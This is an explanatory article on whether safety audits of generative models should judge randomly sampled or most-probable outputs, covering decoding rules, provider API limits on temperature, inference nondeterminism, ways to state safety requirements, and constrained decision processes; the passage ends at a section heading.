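# Whether safety audits of generative models should test sampled or modal outputs

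## What sampled and modal outputs are

A generative model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to possible outputs, such as texts, images or movements of a machine, and produces one of them. The language model behind a chatbot, for example, may give two different answers to the same question because it usually draws its words at random. A safety audit tests whether such a system meets a stated requirement, such as never giving instructions for building a bomb. The auditor feeds in a set of inputs, collects the outputs, and passes each one to a judge, the person or classifier that decides whether it breaks the requirement.

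A generative model has many possible outputs for any one input, so an auditor has to choose which to collect. In a sampled test, the auditor draws one or more outputs at random for each input and reports a rate. In a modal test, the auditor looks only at the model's most probable output for each input, which in statistics is called the mode of the distribution. The choice matters for a safety audit because the same model can pass one test and fail the other.

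In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) explain that safety evaluations can vary in the inputs they try and in the outputs they examine for each input. They observe that most existing work focuses on the inputs, using large sets of harmful requests or searching for prompts that trick the model, and then takes one or a few outputs for each. They define the risk of an input as its harm rate, which is the probability that the judge labels an output sampled from the model as harmful.

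A harm rate depends heavily on the judge. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model answered each of 50 harmful requests 100 times, and several judges measured the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer. The share was 100% with a judge that counts any answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, 80% and 50% with two other judges, and roughly 42% with manual inspection. Some of the answers behind the high figures were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request. With a graded judge, the rate also depends on the threshold for harm. Angell and colleagues used a judge that grades answers from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they counted 0.75 and above as harmful.

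### From probabilities to text

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, gives the usual size of the vocabulary as some 10,000 to 100,000 tokens. At each step the network scores every token in the vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The program picks one token, appends it to the text, and goes through the same step with the longer text, until it picks a token that marks the end. The probability of a complete text is therefore a product:

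p(text) = p(token 1) × p(token 2, given token 1) × p(token 3, given tokens 1 and 2) × …

The decoding rule is the procedure for choosing each token. Plain sampling draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. These probabilities multiply, so the chance of producing a complete text equals the probability the model assigns to it.

Other rules change the probabilities before the draw. Temperature is a number T that sharpens or flattens them. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, a temperature of 0.5 squares them to 0.36 and 0.16, which rescale to about 0.69 and 0.31. Temperatures above 1 make the probabilities more equal. As T approaches 0, the probability of the leading token approaches 1. This limit is greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token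 at every step.

Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens and samples from them. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold p, often between 0.9 and 0.95, so the set is small when a few tokens hold most of the probability and larger when the probability is spread out. Truncating the distribution in these ways differs from lowering the temperature in a way that matters to an auditor, as Zenn and Geiping (2026) point out in *When are likely answers right?*. A low temperature makes an improbable token rarer but still possible, while top-k and top-p give the dropped tokens, and every text that needs one of them, a probability of zero.

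*Mode recovery in neural autoregressive sequence modeling* (Kulikov, Welleck and Cho, 2021) distinguishes the distribution a model has learned from the distribution a decoding rule induces from it. Users see only outputs from the induced distribution. A harm rate therefore describes a model together with a decoding rule, and an auditor who records only the model has left out information needed to interpret the rate.

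### Three meanings of "the most likely output"

People use the phrase "the most likely output" to mean three things. The greedy output is the text that greedy decoding produces. The sequence mode is the single most probable complete text. The modal behaviour is the kind of behaviour, such as refusing or complying, with the highest total probability across all the texts that show it.

A model with only six possible texts can show how sampled and modal outputs differ. Its first token is A, B or C. Four of the texts start with A, and all four are safe. One starts with B and one with C, and both are harmful.

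| First token | Continuation | Probability of the complete text | Judge's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.40) | 0.28 | 0.112 | safe |
| A (0.40) | 0.24, for each of three texts | 0.096 each | safe |
| B (0.35) | 1.00 | 0.35 | harmful |
| C (0.25) | 1.00 | 0.25 | harmful |

Greedy decoding picks A, because its probability of 0.40 is higher than the alternatives' 0.35 and 0.25. It then picks the continuation with probability 0.28, which produces a safe text with probability 0.112. The sequence mode is the text that starts with B, which is harmful and about three times as probable. The modal behaviour is also harmful, since the two harmful texts have a combined probability of 0.60. A modal test that uses greedy decoding would therefore pass this model, even though a sampled test would find harm in six out of ten draws on average.

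Greedy decoding chooses A over B at the first token because 0.40 is greater than 0.35, without considering later tokens. A's probability is then split among four continuations, while B has only one, so the most probable complete output begins with B. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of decoding methods, classes greedy decoding as an approximate search for the mode that may not find it.

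In this tree, lowering the temperature moves samples towards the greedy output and away from the sequence mode. Moving towards the sequence mode would require sharpening whole texts, which means raising the probability of each complete text to a power α and rescaling. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that low-temperature sampling does not do this. Whole-text sharpening favours tokens that lead to a few highly probable texts, while low temperature favours tokens that lead to many improbable ones. *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) illustrates the difference with a two-token example similar in shape to this tree. The calculations for the six texts above are as follows.

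| Decoding rule | Share of texts that start with A | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling at temperature 1 | 40% | 60% |
| Sampling at temperature 0.5 | 46% | 54% |
| Sampling at temperature 0.25 | 58% | 42% |
| Top-k sampling with k = 2 | 53% | 47% |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% |
| Whole texts sharpened with α = 2 | 18% | 82% |
| Exact sequence mode | 0% | 100% |

The model is the same in every row. Depending on the rule, its harm rate is anything from nothing to certainty.

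The tree is an invented example, and how often real models resemble it is an empirical question. The two kinds of sharpening often favor the same branch. In the example that *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) works through, the leading first token also leads to the most probable text, so the two methods differ only in degree. Squaring the probabilities of whole texts cuts the other branch's share to 0.213, while a temperature of 0.5 cuts it to 0.308.

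### How little a long mode weighs

The texts in the tree are only two tokens long, so the mode is more probable there than it usually is in longer texts. Suppose a confident model gives its leading token a probability of 0.9 at every step of a 100-token answer. The answer made of all the leading tokens then has probability 0.9 to the power of 100, or about 0.00003, so someone sampling from the model will see it about once in 38,000 draws. An ordinary sample departs from it at about ten places.

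Welleck and colleagues illustrate the same thing with a coin that lands heads with probability 0.51. The most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, which nobody would take as a description of how the coin behaves. *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (Meister, Wiher and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar pattern in human judgements. People rated stories and summaries produced with several decoding rules. The texts they rated highly tended to have a probability near the average for the model's own samples, while those they rated poorly tended to have a higher probability.

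A mode's behaviour can still be typical. The answer at 0.00003 may be a polite refusal, and nearly all the other draws may be polite refusals in slightly different words, but one text gives no way to tell. Refusals can also be more likely to be the mode because they are short and much alike. Suppose that one stock refusal has probability 0.01 and that a million differently worded compliant answers share the remaining 0.99 equally. The refusal is then the sequence mode by a factor of about 10,000, even though the model complies 99% of the time. This hypothetical example shows why an auditor should want the modal behaviour, and sampling is the only general way to estimate it.

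### When the mode is empty

A language model's sequence mode, its most probable output, can be an empty string. In 2019 Felix Stahlberg and Bill Byrne devised an exact search for the mode of a translation model and found that the most probable German translation was empty for 51.8% of their English sentences. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, repeated the search on other models. The mode was empty for 57.7% of sentences in a Chinese–English translation model, 28.7% of inputs in a small story-writing model, and 70.7% of prompts in LLaMA-7B, a general-purpose model with 7 billion parameters. Two versions of LLaMA-7B trained further to follow instructions had empty modes less often, Alpaca for 16% of prompts and Guanaco for 7.7%. Some of their other modes were also odd, and Guanaco's was often a fragment of the prompt.

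In one example from Yoshida and colleagues, a headline about a bombing in Thailand, the translation model gave the empty string a probability of about 0.0004, so a sampler would return nothing about once in 2,700 tries. The empty string was still the modal output, because the most probable 12-token translation, a good sentence, had a probability of only about 0.00007. When Yoshida and colleagues fixed the output length and searched for the most probable text of that length, the modes of the translation and story models were nearly always fluent, provided the length was sufficient for a sentence. The search took too much computation to run beyond 12 tokens.

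Their explanation applies even to a perfectly trained model. Suppose a paper has 2^100 equally good abstracts, and one training example in a trillion is one of ten pieces of junk. Each good abstract is then less probable than each piece of junk, so the model's mode is junk, even though it samples junk only about once in a trillion draws. They also give the reverse case. If every word of a 100-word story has a one in ten chance of a spelling error, the mode has no errors, while samples contain ten on average and only about 3 in 100,000 have none. In an audit, an exact modal test would make the first model look broken when it is sound, and would miss a fault in the second that affects nearly every user.

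How open-ended a task is strongly affects how probable the mode is and how easily a search can find it. *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding* (Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar, 2022) compares translation with grammar correction, which has few acceptable answers. The grammar model put an average of 40% of its probability on its top output. Beam search, the usual approximate search, carries several partial texts forward at once. It always found the grammar model's true mode when it carried more than ten, but for translation it still missed the mode in over 20% of sentences when it carried 500. Yes-or-no classification resembles the grammar task, while most of what a chatbot writes is more open-ended.

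### What is known for current models

There is little evidence on exact modes beyond this, and any description of a frontier model's sequence mode is a guess. When Yoshida and colleagues wrote, LLaMA-7B and its variants were, to their knowledge, the largest models on which anyone had run an exact search. The search needs the model's next-token probabilities, and Welleck and colleagues noted in 2024 that companies selling access to models increasingly withhold them. Guanaco, which is LLaMA with further training, had a much smaller share of empty modes than LLaMA, so modern chat models may well have fewer too. But they also write longer answers, which makes empty modes more likely.

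Zenn and Geiping tested whether more probable texts are better, using eight decoding methods on recent open models from the Qwen and Olmo families, with at most 8 billion parameters, across six benchmarks. Within a benchmark, more probable answers were often correct, mostly because some questions are easier than others. Among repeated answers to the same question, the link between probability and correctness averaged about zero, except on one mathematics benchmark. Changing a method's settings to produce more probable texts did not reliably improve correctness. The study did not measure safety, but its results give no reason to expect the most probable answer to represent the others.

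Harada et al. (2025), in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, offer limited evidence on the other side. On a constrained puzzle, they looked for a better answer that the models rated as more probable than their greedy one and found none. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini rated its own correct answer far above the alternative. They ask readers to interpret this result narrowly. Greedy decoding should do well on a puzzle with one solution, so the result is weak evidence about open-ended requests.

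An auditor cannot easily approach the sequence mode with more sophisticated sampling either. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) examined samplers designed to target the sharpened distribution over whole texts and found that they miss it under realistic computing budgets. In practice, a "modal test" nearly always means testing one greedy output per input, which is not guaranteed to be the sequence mode.

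### Images

An image diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture by removing the noise step by step, has no usable mode either. Pixel values are continuous, so a single picture has a probability density rather than a probability, and one can at best look for the picture with the highest density. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, built a sampler to find such pictures. Depending on the noise level, it produced cartoon-like drawings or blurry images, even when the training data contained none. The usual samplers do not produce such images. *Breaking the Likelihood-Quality Trade-off in Diffusion Models by Merging Pretrained Experts* (2025) starts from a related trade-off between assigning high probability to real pictures and generating pictures that look good to people.

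Many image systems offer a "deterministic" sampler, a name that can mislead an auditor because only the noise-removal steps are deterministic. The starting noise is still random, so two runs with different starting noise produce different pictures, and neither is a mode. Image models have no sensible modal output to test, so the audit has to use sampled outputs.

### Policies, and the two ways to disagree

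The same choice arises for machines that act. A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action, or its probabilities over actions, in each situation. A language model fits this definition, with the text so far as the situation and the next token as the action. So does the controller of a hybrid truck that sets how much power to take from the engine from moment to moment. A stochastic policy draws its action at random from its probabilities, while its deterministic version always takes the most probable action or the mean one. These two actions are the same for a bell-shaped distribution but can differ for others. For example, a policy that steers left half the time and right half the time has a mean action of straight ahead, which the stochastic version never takes.

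Engineers often train a stochastic policy and then run its deterministic version, so the system that passed the test may have sampled its actions while the one on the road does not. Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026) prove in *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control* that, for a truck controller of this kind, staying within a limit when sampled does not by itself guarantee that the deterministic version will.

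In their result, a sampled test passes while the modal output fails. The same can happen in the six-text model. If the greedy text were the only harmful one, a sampled test would find a harm rate of 11.2%, which a lenient requirement might allow. An operator who later switched to greedy decoding would raise the rate to 100%.

With its original verdicts, the tree shows the opposite disagreement, in which the modal output passes and samples fail. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) states the proposition that if a prompt's greedy answer is safe but its harmful answers have a combined probability above zero, an evaluator who inspects only the greedy answer must underestimate the prompt's risk. Angell and colleagues found this disagreement when they asked five safety-trained language models the same harmful questions thousands of times.

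## Finding out how the deployed system picks its outputs

A harm rate depends on both the model and its decoding rule, so an auditor must first find out which rule the deployed system will use. The audit file should also record who can change that rule and whether the auditor can reproduce it. In late 2026, the answers differ considerably between a chatbot company's servers, a downloadable model and a machine controller.

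### Hosted models with fixed sampling

A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, and outside developers send it requests through an API. For years a request could specify a temperature, and auditors set it to 0 to get greedy outputs. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have now removed that option from their leading models.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 returns an error if a request sets temperature, top-p or top-k to anything but the default, according to the developer guide *Opus 4.7 Breaking Changes, Bedrock GA & Vision Guide* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out all three settings and confirms that Claude Opus 5 has the same restrictions. Opus 5.5 appears to keep them, since Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists the changes from Opus 5 and does not mention a return of the settings. Amazon Web Services' *Claude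 Fable 5* says that model accepts only a temperature of 1 and a top-p of at least 0.99, and does not accept top-k.

OpenAI's restriction applies to its reasoning models, which work through a problem in hidden text before they answer. A thread on the company's developer forum, *GPT-5 models*, reproduces the error message that GPT-5 returns for any temperature except 1, and a user there reports similar limits on the older o1, o3 and o4 models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* likewise tells developers to remove temperature and top-p whenever the model reasons, which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always do. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can run with reasoning turned off, and the instruction does not cover that mode. An auditor could try a greedy test there, but the result would describe the model answering without reasoning, which may not be how its users run it.

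*Gemini 3 デベロッパー ガイド*, the Japanese edition of Google's developer guide, strongly recommended leaving the temperature at 1, and Google's AI Studio website warned that lower values might harm reasoning. One programmer disputes this advice in *Gemini 3.1 pro preview & temperature setting tooltip*, complaining that at 1 the model makes code changes nobody asked for. On 21 July 2026 Google deprecated all three sampling settings. Starting with Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the settings are ignored, and Google announced that using them with later generations would return an error.

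Google Cloud tells developers to remove the sampling settings for Gemini 4 because it says the model manages its own sampling. But the same guide suggests experimenting with sampling parameters to improve results, so an auditor should check with a trial request rather than rely on the guide. Google Cloud also tells Gemini 4 users to stop requesting several candidate answers at once, so a test of sampled outputs needs a separate request for each one.

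### Why a modal test fails through these interfaces

An auditor who can't set the temperature might try to rebuild the greedy output one token at a time. The auditor would find the most probable next token, either from the model's reported probabilities or by sampling it many times and counting, and then send that token back as the start of the model's answer. Developers call this last step prefilling. Anthropic and Google now reject prefilled requests, and OpenAI has withdrawn both token probabilities and the temperature setting for its reasoning models. Hidden reasoning is another obstacle, because the auditor would have to force it along its most probable path too.

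An outside auditor therefore cannot run a modal test on these models through the API. This matters little for judging the deployed service, because users also receive sampled outputs. An auditor who wants greedy outputs for another reason, such as comparison with an older audit, has to ask the provider to generate them internally.

A worse problem is that auditors can believe they ran a modal test when they didn't. OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many providers' models, accepts a temperature setting for Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 5 but silently discards it. An auditor who sends each question once at "temperature 0" gets normal-looking answers and may report them as greedy outputs, when they are single random draws. A second run could give different verdicts.

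A simple check is to ask for something open-ended, such as a short story about anything, 20 times at temperature 0. If the stories already differ in their first few words, the temperature setting almost certainly has no effect. Greedy outputs can also diverge, for reasons explained below, but they usually share a long opening.

### Rules that change without notice

A provider can change the decoding rule without changing the model. Anthropic's *Release Notes* record that the company changed the default top-p for all its models from 0.999 to 0.99 in 2025. The rule could then discard up to the least probable 1% of the distribution at each token, rather than 0.1%, so some very rare texts became impossible to generate. Large sampled tests exist to find such texts, so audits from before and after the change are not strictly comparable.

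The model behind a name can change too. Since 8 October 2026, Google has routed requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash. Google only advised against setting a temperature on the older model, but it ignores the setting on the newer one. An auditor who reruns an old greedy test may now get a different model and a different decoding rule without seeing an error. Going back to an older generation can also be difficult, because Google has limited Gemini 2.5 to existing users since September.

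The audit file should record the date, the model name returned with each response, the settings the auditor sent, and any settings the service rejected. It should also name the service used to reach the model, because Opus 4.7 returns an error for a temperature of 0 through one service and accepts it without effect through another.

### Hosted models with an adjustable temperature

Some providers still let developers choose the temperature. DeepSeek's *The Temperature Parameter* gives a default of 1 and recommends 0 for coding and mathematics, 1.3 for general conversation and translation, and 1.5 for creative writing. If an unwanted token has a probability of 10% at temperature 1 and the only alternative has 90%, the unwanted token never appears at temperature 0, but it appears about 16% of the time at 1.3 and about 19% at 1.5. A greedy audit could therefore suit a coding assistant but provide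 little information about a companion chatbot built on the same model.

Even here, the auditor should check that the setting takes effect in the mode under test. In 2025, DeepSeek's documentation for its reasoning model listed temperature among the settings that the service accepted but did not apply.

An application's developer normally chooses the temperature, and users may never see it. For example, when Opus 4.7 stopped working for some users of the coding tool Cursor, a staff member explained in *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400* that Cursor was still sending a temperature with their requests. An auditor of an application should therefore ask its developer for the settings and test with exactly those.

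An auditor of the underlying model has to consider many applications at once, so it makes sense to sample at both the default temperature and the highest one the provider recommends, and to add a greedy run if the provider recommends a temperature of 0 for any use. Lowering the temperature just to get tidier results is also a statistical mistake, because it changes the quantity the auditor set out to measure.

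### Open weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, anyone can run the model with any decoding rule, and the developer can only recommend one. Alibaba's model card for Qwen3 (2025), a family of open models, recommends a temperature of 0.6, a top-p of 0.95 and a top-k of 20 for reasoning. It tells users not to use greedy decoding, which can worsen the answers and cause endless repetition. DeepSeek's card for R1 (2025) recommends a temperature between 0.5 and 0.7, also to prevent repetition.

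An auditor who tests such a model only under greedy decoding is using a rule that its makers warn against, and most users who follow the instructions will never see those outputs. Testing only the recommended settings is also not enough, because a user can remove the top-k limit by changing one number and bring back the tokens it excluded. An audit of open weights should cover the recommended settings, untruncated sampling at temperature 1, at least one higher temperature, and greedy decoding. If the concern is deliberate misuse, the audit should use the highest harm rate among these, because a malicious user can choose the rule that produces it. Such a user can also retrain the weights, a danger that no choice of decoding rule addresses.

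### Products that vote, filter or switch models

Some products draw several answers and return only one. Suppose a service draws five, sorts them into refusals and compliant answers, and returns one from the larger group. If a single draw complies with a harmful request 30% of the time, the service complies about 16% of the time. With 25 draws, the figure falls to about 2%. But if a single draw complies 60% of the time, voting among five raises the rate to about 68%. Voting pushes a product towards the model's modal behaviour, which may differ from its greedy output. Neither a greedy nor a sampled test of the bare model measures this product, so the auditor has to put each request through the whole product repeatedly and count the refusals and compliant answers.

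The same applies to filters. Anthropic runs classifiers, separate programs that look for dangerous content, alongside its recent models. When a classifier blocks a request to Opus 5.5, Anthropic returns a response marked as a refusal and identifies the policy area. The application's developer can have another model answer instead. For Fable 5.2, Anthropic allows Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 as substitutes.

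Suppose a model answers a certain request harmfully 10% of the time, and a filter blocks 90% of the harmful answers and none of the safe ones. Users then see a harmful answer 1% of the time. If the blocked requests go to a second, unfiltered model that answers harmfully 20% of the time, the total rises to 2.8%. An auditor who tests only the first model and its filter would miss most of that harm.

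The auditor should also store the reason the service returns for each refusal. Without it, nobody can separate the model's refusals from the filter's, and readers may mistake the product's harm rate for the model's. The difference matters if the provider later relaxes the filter or offers the model to selected customers without it.

### Controllers that run with their noise off

If a controller is trained with random actions but shipped without them, the modal test matches deployment. A good score for the random version cannot replace that test, as Rownak and colleagues' proof about truck controllers shows. The auditor should ask whether the shipped version takes the most probable action or the mean action, and then run that version in full.

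Even with the sampling noise switched off, the auditor needs many runs over different conditions, because traffic, weather and sensor errors still vary. But the auditor has no reason to draw several actions in the same situation. If the maker leaves the noise on in the shipped machine, the sampled test is the right one.

### Why temperature 0 does not always give the same text

On real servers, greedy decoding often produces different text for the same request, even though in principle it has no randomness. *Opus 4.7 Breaking Changes, Bedrock GA & Vision Guide* notes that Anthropic never guaranteed identical outputs at temperature 0. Many services also accept a seed, a number that fixes the random draws, but Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* promises only a "best effort" to repeat a response with the same seed.

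This happens because computers keep a limited number of digits when they add, so the order of the additions can change the result. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 gives 1.00 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total then rounds to 1.01. A language model performs billions of such additions for every token.

A server handles requests from many users in a batch, and its software may group the additions used to compute token scores differently for batches of different sizes. One user's token scores therefore depend very slightly on how busy the server is. This usually doesn't change the output, but if the top two tokens have almost equal scores, it can change which one ranks first, and the text then differs from that point on.

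Many large models amplify the effect because they send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, called experts. When two experts are nearly tied, rounding can send the token to a different one, which changes the scores much more than rounding alone does. Some systems also cap how many tokens an expert takes from each batch, so other people's requests can displace a token from its usual expert.

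In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab gave a large Qwen3 model the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0, asking it about the physicist Richard Feynman. They received 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City.

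The differences are sometimes larger. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Jiayi Yuan and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model under greedy decoding on different hardware and with different batch sizes. Its accuracy varied by up to 9% and its answer length by up to 9,000 tokens. In long reasoning, the top two tokens are nearly tied at many points, and picking the other one early on can lead to a different conclusion.

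This instability is a bigger problem for a modal test than for a sampled one. Suppose the first token decides whether a model refuses, and the probability of refusing is 50.1%. A small rounding change can turn a pass into a failure under greedy decoding, while the sampled harm rate stays at about 50%. An auditor who runs a greedy test should therefore repeat it several times per input and report any input that gets different verdicts.

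Engineers can remove the variation on servers they control. Horace He and colleagues rewrote the main operations so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch size, after which all 1,000 answers were identical. In a test with a smaller model, the change slowed the job from 26 seconds to 42. Yuan and colleagues store the weights at the usual precision but calculate with more digits, which makes the order of nearly tied tokens less likely to change. An auditor with open weights can also keep the hardware, software version and batch size the same. A customer of a hosted service can do none of this and should save every output word for word, so that others can at least check the judge's verdicts.

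### Which test matches which deployment

| Deployment | Who sets the decoding rule | Test that matches | Use of a greedy test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, fixed sampling | Provider | Sampled, through the same service and with default settings | Impossible through the API |
| Hosted model, adjustable temperature | Application developer | Sampled, at the application's own temperature | Matches only applications that run at 0; repeat it |
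| Open weights | Whoever runs the model | Sampled under several rules, with the highest harm rate reported | One of the rules to cover |
| Product that votes among samples | Product developer | Repeated requests to the whole product | Does not represent the product |
| Product with a filter or a substitute model | Provider and product developer | Repeated requests to the whole product, with refusal reasons stored | Does not represent the product |
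| Controller with its noise off | Manufacturer | Modal, on the shipped version under many conditions | This is the main test |
| Controller with its noise on | Manufacturer | Sampled, under many conditions | Useful only if someone may switch the noise off |

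## Stating the safety requirement so that it can be tested

Once the auditor knows the decoding rule, the next step is to write the requirement as a formula. "The model must not help people build weapons" could mean that it never helps, or that it helps at most once in a thousand tries, and the same test result can satisfy one reading and violate the other.

Most safety requirements for generative models take one of four forms. In the formulas below, x is an input, y is an output the deployed system produces for x, and C(x, y) is the cost, a number that measures how bad y is. E is the average and P is the probability, both taken over inputs and random draws.

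| Form | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on average cost | E[C(x, y)] ≤ d | A warehouse robot causes at most $5 of damage per shift on average |
| Limit on the probability of violation | P(C(x, y) > 0) ≤ δ | At most 1 answer in 1,000 contains weapon instructions |
| Ban on any violation | C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every x and every y the system can produce | The model never reveals a stored password |
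| Required share | E[f(y)] = s, where f(y) is 1 if the output has a feature and 0 if not | Half of the generated portraits of doctors show women |

If the deployed system is deterministic, a modal test shows directly what it does with each tested input, but systems that sample are a harder case.

### Average cost

A sampled test suits a limit on average cost, because the mean cost of the draws approaches the true average as more are taken. Its main weakness is that it can miss a rare but very large cost. Suppose one robot shift in 1,000 causes $10,000 of damage and the others cause none. The true average is $10, twice the limit, but a test of 500 shifts has a 61% chance of including no accident, in which case the auditor would report an average of zero. The requirement should therefore specify how large a single cost can get, or set a separate limit on severe accidents.

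A modal test measures the cost of only the most likely output for each input. The average cost over all outputs could be much higher or lower, so the test can't show whether the model meets the limit on average cost.

### Probability of violation

*Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2022) recommends a cost that is 1 when a behaviour occurs and 0 when it does not. The average cost is then the behaviour's frequency, so a limit on average cost limits how often the behaviour occurs. People can choose this limit without first measuring typical costs. In one of the paper's tasks, a video-game character has to stay off forbidden terrain 99% of the time.

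"99% of the time" here refers to moments of play, and the requirement has to state that unit. If each step has an independent 1% chance of touching the terrain, a run of 100 steps has a 63% chance of touching it at least once. If the violations cluster instead, 99 runs in 100 may have none while the other breaks the rule at every step. For a language model, the unit could be an answer or a whole conversation.

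A sampled test estimates the harm rate directly, whereas a modal test provides very little information about it. The six-text model, for example, had a safe greedy output but a harm rate of 60%. A harmful greedy output proves that the harm rate is at least the probability of that text, but for a long answer this probability may be one in many thousands.

### Bans

Testing either sampled or modal outputs can show that a model breaks a ban, because one violation is enough. A violation found by greedy decoding counts even if the deployed system samples at a normal temperature. Top-k and top-p sampling always keep the most probable token, so the system can still produce the greedy text.

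Neither modal nor sampled testing can confirm that a system that samples will never produce a forbidden output. A modal test that finds no violations clears only one output per input tested, and a sampled test that finds none supports only an upper confidence bound on the violation rate. A language model with untruncated sampling cannot meet a "never" requirement, because the softmax gives every token a probability above zero and so, rounding aside, every harmful text has some chance of appearing. A developer who promises "never" has to make the forbidden outputs impossible, for example with a filter, and the auditor then has to examine that mechanism as well as its outputs. Otherwise, the requirement should be that the probability of a forbidden output is very small.

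Agents that act over many steps need a more exact ban. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) distinguishes "almost sure" limits from "anytime" limits. The total cost must respect an almost sure limit at the end of every possible run, while the running total must respect an anytime limit at every moment. A trading program that overdraws an account at noon and repays it by evening meets the almost sure limit but breaks the anytime limit.

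### Required shares

A requirement that half of all portraits show women applies to the portraits as a group, so no single portrait can satisfy or break it. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (2020) calls such requirements distributional and contrasts them with pointwise requirements, which each output must meet separately. Its experiments balance gender and profession in biographies written by a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Some experiments combine the two kinds of requirement, for instance by requiring every biography to be about a scientist while also correcting the gender balance.

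A requirement on the share of outputs with some trait cannot be tested under greedy decoding, because greedy decoding does not preserve shares. Suppose a model that writes short biographies of doctors makes 55% of them about men, and that the first token settles the gender. Greedy decoding turns this 55/45 split into 100/0. It does the same to a nearly even split of 50.1/49.9. Lowering the temperature also widens the split, and at 0.5, 55/45 becomes about 60/40.

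With many different prompts, the greedy outputs can have a mixed share, but that share measures how many prompts favor each group. If a model produces 55% women for five professions and 45% for five others, the sampled share is 50% overall and close to that in every profession. The greedy share is also 50% overall, but the outputs are all women for five professions and all men for the other five. An auditor who reports only the total would miss this, so the requirement should specify whether the share applies to each prompt or to all of them together.

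The arithmetic is certain, but it is unclear how large the effect is in real products. Bias audits that measure the same shares under both greedy decoding and sampling are hard to find. Most real texts also reveal gender through several tokens, which makes the greedy result harder to predict from the sampled share.

A share requirement therefore needs a sampled test with a stated tolerance. One hundred draws from a balanced model will typically give a share between about 40% and 60%. For portraits, the auditor must also vary the starting noise, since a fixed seed can return the same picture a hundred times. A modal test is informative only when the product uses greedy decoding, because its users then get the 100/0 split.

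### Why the best policy may have to randomise

For systems that act, engineers usually write an average-cost limit as a constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states after each action, and a reward for each action in each state. The constrained version adds one or more costs, each with its own limit:

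maximise E[total reward], subject to E[total cost k] ≤ d_k for every cost k

In an ordinary decision process with finitely many states and actions, at least one optimal policy is deterministic. Roy and colleagues note that this is not always true when there are cost limits.

A process with one state and two actions shows why. The risky action has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and the safe action has a reward and cost of 0. If a policy takes the risky action with probability p, its average reward and average cost are both p, so p for the best policy equals the limit on average cost.

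| Limit on average cost | Best policy | Its deterministic version | Average cost of the deterministic version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Risky 60% of the time | Always risky | 1, which breaks the limit |
| 0.4 | Risky 40% of the time | Always safe | 0, which meets the limit but earns no reward |

A sampled test of the first policy would measure an average cost near 0.6 and correctly pass the policy. If the manufacturer then ships the deterministic version, it violates the requirement on every run. With a limit of 0.4, the same switch is safe but makes the product useless. For continuous controls, such as a truck's engine power, Rownak and colleagues prove a bound on the gap between the two versions.

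The best policy needs little randomness. According to *Efficient Inference and Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Dong and Lam, 2019), the best policy under a single limit is deterministic in every state but one, where it mixes two actions. If the limit is too loose to affect the choice, the best policy can be fully deterministic. *Reinforcement Learning* (Krishnamurthy, 2015) gives the more general result that with L limits, the best policy randomises in at most L states.

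To see why, suppose users send a chatbot four harmful requests equally often. Answering any of them has a cost of 1, refusing has a cost of 0, and the rewards for answering are 4, 3, 2 and 1. A limit of 0.4 on the average cost allows an average of 1.6 answers for every four requests. The best policy always answers the first request, answers the second 60% of the time, and refuses the other two. It needs randomness only for the second request, which the limit allows it to answer some of the time but not always. With greedy decoding, the chatbot always answers the second request too, and the average cost rises to 0.5.

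Randomness in only a few states can still matter a great deal, because the system may visit one of them on every run. An auditor should also not assume that a real system randomises in only a few states. The theorem describes the exact optimum, but training usually leaves a neural network with some randomness in almost every state.

### Asking for a deterministic policy from the start

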